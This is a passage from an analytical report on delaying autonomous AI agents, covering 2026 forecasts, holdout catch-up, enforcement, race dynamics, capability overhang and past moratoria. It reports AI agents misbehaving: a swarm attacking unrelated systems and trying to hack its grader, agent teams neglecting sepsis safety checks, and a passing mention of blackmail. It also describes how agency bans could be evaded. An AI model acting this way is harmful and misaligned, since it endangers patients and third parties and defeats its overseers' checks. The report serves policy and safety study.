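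Someone who gives great weight to future generations should mainly use the rows for humanity as a whole. At today's level of danger, the break-even rate in those rows is 7.5 times lower than the rate for people alive today, so waiting would be justified even if safety progress were much slower. Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight and thinks an idealised, well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. But concern for the future does not justify waiting until the risk is zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies the same trade-off to humanity as a whole and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble.

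Rising danger is a reason for a shorter delay. If AI tools make it easier to build biological weapons and defences do not keep up, each year of waiting is riskier than the last. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time such AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Carlsmith treats this as one argument for pausing earlier, before such abilities have spread. He also points out that the extra danger counts against waiting only if a safe superintelligence would remove it, and that the years after superintelligence arrives could be dangerous too.

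### How tools change the cost

Deferring agents gives up less than a full pause would, because people can keep using and improving AI tools. Aguirre expects tools to provide almost everything people want from more autonomous AI, for instance by making medical researchers much more productive. If the risk from AI is 20% and tools cut the yearly death rate from 0.75% to 0.5%, the break-even rate for people alive today would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points.

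A large medical advance could justify a very long delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. However, he doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Over a few years, the savings would probably come mostly from economic gains that need no trials, such as cheaper software and services.

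### When a strict condition costs too much

The strictest exit conditions, such as a formal proof or near-unanimous agreement, could prolong a delay well past the point where it breaks even. If the remaining risk from AI is 1% and another year of work would remove a tenth of it, the gain is 0.1 percentage points. That only just breaks even for humanity as a whole and falls far short for people alive today. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who demand standards this strict without asking how quickly safety is improving.

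A condition with no deadline could also turn a temporary restriction into a permanent one. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people deciding will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group of leaders may have its own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent endless delay unless a single government or an international body controls the timing.

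He therefore also models a policy in which release depends on test results instead of a date. Developers release the system early if it keeps passing safety tests and continue working on it if it fails. The tests in his model are weak, since a system with a 10% risk of causing catastrophe fails each one 10% of the time. That system would pass four in a row 66% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 41% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they cannot show whether another year's work has cut the risk by half a percentage point. Regulators would have to estimate that reduction from expert judgement, and experts disagree about the size of the risk.

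## How long the window could last

The time a delay adds depends on how long capable agents would take to arrive without it, and on how long the people holding back could stop others from going ahead. Estimates of both got shorter during 2026.

### The time available without a deferral

Forecasters usually try to predict when AI research will be automated, because progress after that point would depend much less on people. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

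They compared several methods.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
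| Davidson's simple model, if progress feeds itself | 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates agree partly because the methods share evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else, and other methods rely on Anthropic's figures or on what staff say about their own productivity. If those sources exaggerate the speedup, several of the dates are too early. The full model's date also moved later when the group required it to match a smaller speedup in May. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. They also could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed to predict the speedup.

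The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in one year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Twelve weeks later, the whole group thought 2027 was likely. Because the forecasts changed so much that autumn, they could also move back.

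METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date. It uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR objects that a single parameter in the larger model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. But METR published its forecast in February, months before its staff found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had probably doubled. If progress everywhere ran at twice the pace METR assumed, the five and a half years from now to mid-2032 would shrink to less than three, moving the date to 2029. This adjustment is crude because the model may already include some of the acceleration.

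Without a deferral, AI could automate its own research within a few months or not for more than five years. Only the far end of that range gives enough time for another law that takes as long as the EU's AI Act did.

Dangerous agents could arrive sooner than automated research. In his September essay, Amodei discusses the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

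### How quickly a holdout catches up

A deferral is unlikely to cover everyone, and better algorithms let those outside it make progress with fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose the leading developer stops, and a holdout that has a fraction $f$ of its computing power keeps going. If the computing power needed halves every $H$ months, the holdout catches up after $t$ months, when

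$$2^{-t/H} = f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = H \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

With 10% of the leader's computing power and an eight-month halving time, that is 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months.

| Halving time | Holdout with 10% of the leader's computing power | Holdout with 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (AI doubles the pace) | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 months (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 17 months | 33 months |
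| 8 months (central estimate) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months (slow end) | 47 months | 93 months |
| 16 months (research slows by half) | 53 months | 106 months |

The 2024 estimate covers years when AI did little of the research. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests the top row may now be closer to the truth, at least for a holdout with equally good AI.

Stopping earlier does not lengthen the window in this model. If a dangerous agent needs ten times the leader's present computing power at today's efficiency, and nobody buys more chips, the leader would build one in 27 months and the holdout in 53, so a deferral still adds about 27 months. Stopping earlier would help only if research were going to speed up, as most of the forecasts above assume.

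Several things could give the leaders more time. The formula assumes the holdout starts with all the leader's methods, but companies keep many of them secret. It also assumes algorithms improve at the same rate after the leader stops. If the laboratories bound by the deferral had been making half the discoveries, research would slow by half and both times would double. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, which a small holdout could not afford to try.

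Other assumptions work against the leaders. If the holdout also doubles its stock of chips every year, the two trends add up, and

$$t = \frac{\log_2 (1/f)}{1/8 + 1/12}$$

This comes to 16 months for a holdout with 10% and 32 months for one with 1%. Theft could cut the time much further. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the instructions for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

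Deferring agency would slow research on algorithms less than a full pause would. A full pause would stop most of the world's best-equipped researchers from improving algorithms, but under a deferral they would keep improving them for tools, and many of the same improvements would help a holdout build agents. A fixed cap on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer who stays at the cap for three years will end up with results that would take about 23 times as much computing power today. To hold capability still, regulators would have to halve the cap every eight months. The difficulty of restricting research on algorithms is one reason Carlsmith doubts that anyone could sustain a halt for decades.

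### Enforcing a ban on agency

The catch-up times assume that a holdout has to train its own model. It may not have to if a ban on agents leaves tools on sale, because the same model can run as a tool or as an agent. If a developer releases a strong tool that anyone can download, a holdout can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop and training it further. Suppose that extra training takes 1% of the computing power that went into the original model. A holdout with 1% of the leader's computing power could then start the training at once, and the 53 months in the table would drop to the few months the training takes.

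Delaying agents would therefore probably require stopping developers from releasing the strongest tools for download. Companies that run models on their own servers have more control. They can see when a customer's program sends requests around the clock, and Anthropic classified what its customers' agents were doing in its study of autonomy. But a customer can split the work between several accounts or several companies' models, and can have a person click "approve" without reading anything.

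Inspectors would find companies' internal use even harder to judge. A laboratory could sell only tools while running the same models as agents in its own research. Inspectors could not distinguish tool use from agent use by measuring chip use, so they would need records of what people asked the models to do and which actions the models took.

The extra training is easier to define, because teaching a model to act well over long tasks takes practice environments and a lot of trial and error. A rule against this training would leave only clumsy agents made by putting a tool in a loop. But developers also use trial and error to make tools better at mathematics and programming. A regulator would have to decide how many steps make a practice task count as agent training, and a company could break long tasks into short ones to stay under the limit.

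### How long each kind of restraint could hold

Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A company that burns its lead slows down only for as long as it can stay ahead, while one that drops out accepts that others will overtake it. Either can act without anyone else's agreement. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research that others can use, but those still racing remain as dangerous as before.

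One company's lead gives it little time to delay. Amodei says American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (reported in Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Combined with the catch-up calculation, these leads give a rough limit for each kind of restraint.

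| Who holds back | Who ends the window | Approximate limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | Its nearest American rival | A few months |
| All American companies | Chinese developers | 6 to 12 months |
| The United States, China and their allies | A holdout with 10% of the leader's computing power | 13 to 27 months |
| The same, with better control of chips | A holdout with 1% | 27 to 53 months |

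The first two limits apply only if restraint must end as soon as a rival catches up. All four limits concern the training of new models, so a ban on agency that left strong tools open to copying could fail sooner. Even the time in the last row is less than half of what Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to take.

Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation. Governments already exist to solve problems like this, where each company would prefer that everyone slow down but none will go first. They can also act quickly. In June 2026, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). This shows a government can stop a company from selling a model that already has customers, which is a large part of what a deferral would require. But three weeks is a very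 short test, and taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from using it.

No body plays the same role between countries, and Carlsmith is not sure that one should, because a world authority over AI could itself abuse its power. He thinks existing arrangements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, nuclear inspections and export controls could all contribute to effective international restraint. But a new government could pull its country out of an agreement, other countries might cheat or never join, and forcing them to comply could start a war. He also considers a proposal in which rivals restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but he finds it dangerously unstable because it fails once a country can defend itself against sabotage.

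### Why the incentives may resemble a stag hunt

Carlsmith argues that the race between countries, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may not be one if it risks extinction. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise shapes the world that follows. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and the rival otherwise shapes the world. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the result is somewhere between what the two want.

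The table gives one country's expected value under invented assumptions. The country values the world it would shape at 1, the world its rival would shape at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First country goes slowly | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
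| First country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.35 |

Each country's best response is to copy its rival. This is a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Neither country needs inspectors to make it go slowly if it is confident that the other will. With these values, the first country should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to do the same. Inspections, early concessions and public commitments can raise that confidence. Insisting that the other side is bound to cheat lowers it, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

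The result depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks rushing is. If the first country puts the extinction risk from its own rush below 32.5%, and nothing else changes, it prefers to rush even when its rival goes slowly. Carlsmith recognises that some leaders may not believe in the risk at all, and might refuse an agreement even if everyone else kept it. In other versions of his example, a second rushing country adds danger of its own, and both countries do best to go slowly whatever the other does.

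The stag hunt describes a race to superintelligence better than it describes the competition to sell agents. Like Tegmark's argument about AGI, it fits agents less well because a single new agent is not dangerous enough for a country to gain by holding it back. A deferral of agents therefore could not rely on countries' self-interest alone.

### What companies and governments tried in 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The 2023 commitment could have obliged it to drop out of the AI race, and was much easier to make when a pause seemed far off.

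By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They say companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask for the ability to slow AI development, but don't say when anyone should use it or for how long.

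On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoping to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Amodei thinks alignment researchers could use that time to reduce the risk greatly. The first step is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, which would need government support because competition law restricts such agreements. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they will cooperate and others can verify that they are doing so.

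The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on this kind of signal, but agreeing in public is easy. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

Some critics did not want the companies to set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its lead, so even a sincere proposal from Anthropic serves its interests.

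The legal problem appeared within a week. On 18 September, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests how companies could hold safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives each company's lawyers a reason to advise against making any promise to a rival. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

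The White House instead chose a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive and said the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

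### A waiting period for self-improvement

The most specific proposal came on 30 November from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

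Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those days, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for capability research, which is one way to speed up safety relative to capabilities. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards. It says no security incident caused the delay. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

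Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop. On the same assumption, the proposed legal periods would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait. Häggström recognises this, and assumes only for the sake of argument that they would make no progress.

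Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors do too. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He thinks the companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Mowshowitz and Buterin have defended it. Stopping alone would probably add little time directly, because the nearest rival is only months behind. Supporters of unilateral stopping therefore have to rely mostly on its effect on governments and other companies, which is much harder to predict.

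Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. He is less convinced by Anthropic's "Race to the Top", its plan to lead the industry in order to draw other companies towards better safety practices. He thinks the plan also draws them into a faster race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

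### Whether any of these efforts targets agency

None of these efforts is aimed at delaying agents in particular. The employees' statement is about automating AI research, and the White House accord is about how companies govern themselves. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would restrict both tools and agents. During that time, a company could not ask a new chatbot for advice on training its successor, but it could sell a new agent to customers.

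Amodei's reason for slowing down now also conflicts with the case for a tool period. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying those models to prevent such behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn from today's agents. Like Bostrom's advice to build quickly but release slowly, this argument counts against a deferral that stops developers from building agents, but not against one that only keeps agents off the market.

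The waiting period is still the closest template for deferring agency, because it restricts how a company uses a model it has already trained. Enforcing it requires someone to see how the company uses the model internally, and Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators do this. The same evaluators could check that a company ran a new model only as a tool for its first 90 days, a short deferral that a regulator could extend.

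## The capability overhang that a delay could create

Even a delay that everyone observed could do harm when it ended. Developers would have spent the delay improving the models behind their tools, and could then turn those models into agents far stronger than any people had used before. The sixth premise holds only if this capability overhang does not make the arrival of agents worse than it would have been without the delay.

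*Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis from AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, gives two conditions for a restriction to cause rapid progress later. The restriction has to end suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and progress has to be able to catch up to where it would have been without the restriction.

### Unused chips

The more familiar worry is that chips would keep improving during a delay. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes this scenario with a five-year ban on all AI progress. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train systems with far more computing power than before, and progress is extremely fast until capabilities return to their old trend. The post looks for this pattern in other technologies and finds no examples.

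In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the author accepted land speed records as a partial example of overhang, and a commenter proposed the American navy as another example. Between the world wars, a treaty and the Depression held back shipbuilding while aircraft kept improving. During the Second World War, the country added 27 large carriers to its original seven. Another commenter replied that the navy grew because there was a war. The example resembles delaying AI agents, since planes improved while carrier construction slowed, but it can't show that the restriction caused the later surge.

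Delaying agents would leave few chips idle, because developers would keep using them to train and run tools. But any chip that runs a tool can also run an agent once the restriction ends. A reader of the AI Impacts analysis estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. By those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies of the model, so strong agents could arrive suddenly and in large numbers.

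### How big the jump could be

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the size of the jump. It is an illustration, and it assumes that METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, $T = 3.6$ months, would continue. Let $L$ be the length of the deferral in months, and let $g$ be the share of the doublings that would still happen in the underlying models if nobody trained them as agents. When the deferral ends, agents' time horizons jump by a factor of

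$$2^{gL/T}$$

Growth then resumes at its old pace, so any capability beyond the jump arrives $(1-g)L$ months later than it would have without the delay.

| Doublings that continue | Length of deferral | Jump in time horizon | Delay to later milestones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 year | about 10 times | none |
| All | 2 years | about 100 times | none |
| Half | 1 year | about 3 times | 6 months |
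| Half | 2 years | about 10 times | 1 year |
| None | 1 year | none | 1 year |
| None | 2 years | none | 2 years |

A tenfold jump from a time horizon of 27 hours would take agents to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and a hundredfold jump to well over a year of work.

If agents' time horizons keep doubling at the same pace during a one-year deferral, the deferral adds no time before a danger that is three years away. The earlier formula for safety work therefore overstates the gain, because it counts the whole deferral as added time. People would face the danger on the original date, with one year less experience of weaker agents. Dangers that would have arrived during the deferral would arrive as soon as it ended. Suppose agents become dangerous at eight times today's time horizon, which they would reach in about 11 months. A one-year deferral would then gain about five weeks,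 and the first agents released afterwards would already be past the dangerous level.

Past trends give some support to the assumption that half the doublings would continue. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months on METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards. The post tentatively links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. If a deferral stopped all of that training and the old pace returned, about half the doublings would be lost. But a deferral would allow much of the training to continue, because it teaches models to solve mathematics problems or write short programs. The post also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

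AI Impacts thinks developers would partly catch up after a delay, but does not know how far. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they have already done a smaller one. Another is that progress brings in revenue, investment and skilled staff, which a delay would reduce. Deferring agents would weaken this second reason, because companies would still earn money from tools. But they would have had no practice in training stronger agents.

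### How much ability lies unused in a model

The best early evidence on latent ability comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, access to software tools, and scaffolds, which are programs that run a model in a loop and pass information between its steps. It compares the techniques by estimating how much more computing power the main training would have needed to produce the same improvement.

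Most of the techniques improved a model as much as training it with more than five times the computing power would have, and some as much as training it with more than 20 times. For example, researchers taught a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

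Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also limited to one kind of task. They suggested a "safety buffer", with precautions beginning before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous, because someone may improve the model later. Under a deferral, regulators would have to judge each tool partly by the agent someone could turn it into.

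The choice of scaffold still affects the performance of recent models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault count as failures. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of this gap. More capable models did not reliably depend less on the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real bugs from open-source projects.

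Elaborate scaffolds may add little once a model has a basic loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with a very simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about the same as a coin toss. If this holds for later models, developers could get most of the benefit of a scaffold after a deferral without years of engineering. But companies had already trained both models in this test to act as agents.

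Several studies have measured how much that training improves a fixed model. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects earlier results on SWE-bench Verified, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports newer ones.

| Model | Before agent training | After agent training | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first team | 6.4% | 38.0% | *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents* |
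| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, second team | 14.3% | 40.2% | *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents* |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.4% | 65.0% | *Arctic-SWE* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.2% | 65.7% | *Arctic-SWE* |

The older gains are larger, but both teams used a stronger model as a teacher, so some of the ability came from the teacher. The newer models had probably received some agent training already, so their gains understate what training could bring out in a pure tool. *PivotRL* (2026) found an average gain of about 14 percentage points across coding, web search and two other kinds of agent work.

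The skills also carry over between kinds of work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained on long office tasks improved on two software benchmarks, although its training included no software engineering. After a delay, a developer might therefore not need to train agents separately for every job. The result also makes it harder to exempt agent training in one harmless field from a delay, because the skills could carry over to other fields.

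It is less clear whether training releases ability that a model already has or creates new ability. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by giving a small model 64 attempts at each question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once before agent training and 81 afterwards, gaining five and losing one.

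Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do. Their evidence is weak because it rests on six questions, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The untrained model could already solve 76 of the 81 questions, so most of the ability was there before training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether training expands ability depends on the model, because training can only work with skills the model already has. If so, better tools would leave more ability for later agent training to bring out.

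None of these studies took a leading model with no agent training and measured how far such training would extend its time horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls separating the model's own ability from the scaffold's contribution the field's most consequential open measurement problem. The share $g$ could therefore be well above or below a half. The jump would probably take months, because reinforcement learning now uses much more computing power than the lightweight techniques of 2023.

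### Strong tools in the hands of a later agent

Some of the stored ability would be in the tools that agents could use, not in the agents themselves. People once expected the first goal-seeking AI systems to be poor at planning and forecasting, and so to have little influence. But after a long period of developing tools and not agents, even a weak agent could get plans from a strong tool. Supporters of this "planning overhang" argument add that the tools would help the agent more than they help people, because people can already plan at a human level. Some conclude that developers should speed up agents and slow down planning tools, which is the opposite of deferral.

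The argument was stronger when people expected agents and language models to be separate systems. Agents now run on language models, so the jump calculated above already includes their skill at planning, and counting it again would exaggerate the overhang.

The overhang argument does matter when an agent is weaker than the tools available to it. A stolen or freely downloadable agent could send questions to a company's best chatbot, and the company might not be able to tell them from a customer's. But people would have had the same tools throughout the delay, and could have used them to repair the software that such an agent might attack. The argument also counts against alignment research that only makes tools more accurate, since a later agent would benefit from that accuracy too.

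### Failures that appear only in working agents

A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous if people have had little chance to learn how agents fail. Some failures appear only when several agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine agents running the same model. A project manager divided the team's job into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

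One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

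Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. When the job was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different job.

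Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on the sepsis job to diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident leaves helping to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and, when they found that it was missing sick patients, less likely to try to fix it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, but much less of the gap on the news job.

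Reviewing one another's work and using a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The study covers only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

A tool that answers one person's questions has no teammates, so researchers who had only such tools would have had little chance of discovering that an agent may leave a problem to its teammates. The blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied also occurred when models were acting as agents.

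### Gradual release and its alternatives

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition to more powerful AI would give the public and governments time to understand it and adapt. That September, the alignment researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would deprive researchers of feedback from stronger models and could end in a sudden jump. Both were writing before agents worked well. Amodei now makes a similar argument about learning from today's agents, although he wants progress to slow down. Carlsmith supports restraint but lists overhangs among the ways it could backfire, because the stored-up progress could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to it.

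If AI capabilities double half as often during a one-year delay in release, the jump at the end equals six months of ordinary progress. That would be harder to deal with in one step, but under gradual release people have recently faced roughly that much progress every six months.

Researchers can also study agents without releasing them. AI Impacts points out that safety researchers could get most of the benefit of stronger models if laboratories shared them privately. The sepsis experiment needed only a research program and synthetic patient records. Private research does less to replace society's adaptation, which largely requires widespread use, although alarming demonstrations could prompt some adaptation. A laboratory would also learn little from private research about how criminals use agents, or how customers gradually stop checking what agents do.

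If laboratories could still build agents during a delay, developers would keep improving them in private. Nearly all the doublings would continue, and the jump at the end would be close to the full tenfold for each year of delay. A strict ban on agent training would make the jump smaller, but people would know less about the agents that eventually arrived.

Regulators could avoid the jump by releasing agents in stages. AI Impacts prefers a ceiling that rises gradually to one that expires. Suppose laboratories have kept building agents in private during a one-year deferral, and their best agents have ten times the time horizon of any on sale. If regulators then let the permitted time horizon double every 3.6 months, customers would see the usual pace of progress, one year late. The laboratories' agents would stay ten times ahead, and someone might steal one. If regulators allowed progress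 at twice the usual pace, the gap would close in a year. After a deferral of $L$ months, progress at $r$ times the usual pace would close the gap in $L/(r-1)$ months. Any such schedule would fail if a rival released stronger agents first.

Supporters of deferral can also argue that a jump would do less harm than a gradual rise if institutions were ready for it. Governments had no rules for coding agents when the agents spread in 2025, so a gradual start did not by itself lead governments to prepare. Two years of setting up tests and liability rules could make even a tenfold jump easier to manage.

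Regulators would still need to know which failures to prepare for. A regulator who had never tested a team of agents might well have required the agents to review one another's work, as human programmers commonly do. Srinivasan and colleagues found that this was unreliable by running each kind of team about 30 times with each model and comparing the results. Under a deferral, researchers could run such tests only if the rules still allowed laboratories to build agents.

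## What past moratoria achieved with the time they gained

Scientists and governments have paused risky research several times since the 1950s, usually to gain time to write rules or work out how to enforce them. Everyone complied with one of these pauses, while another was proposed but never began.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the altered bacteria might escape and cause cancer, and the two dropped the experiment. Within two years, new methods had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different species. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues therefore asked scientists worldwide, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), to put off two kinds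 of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

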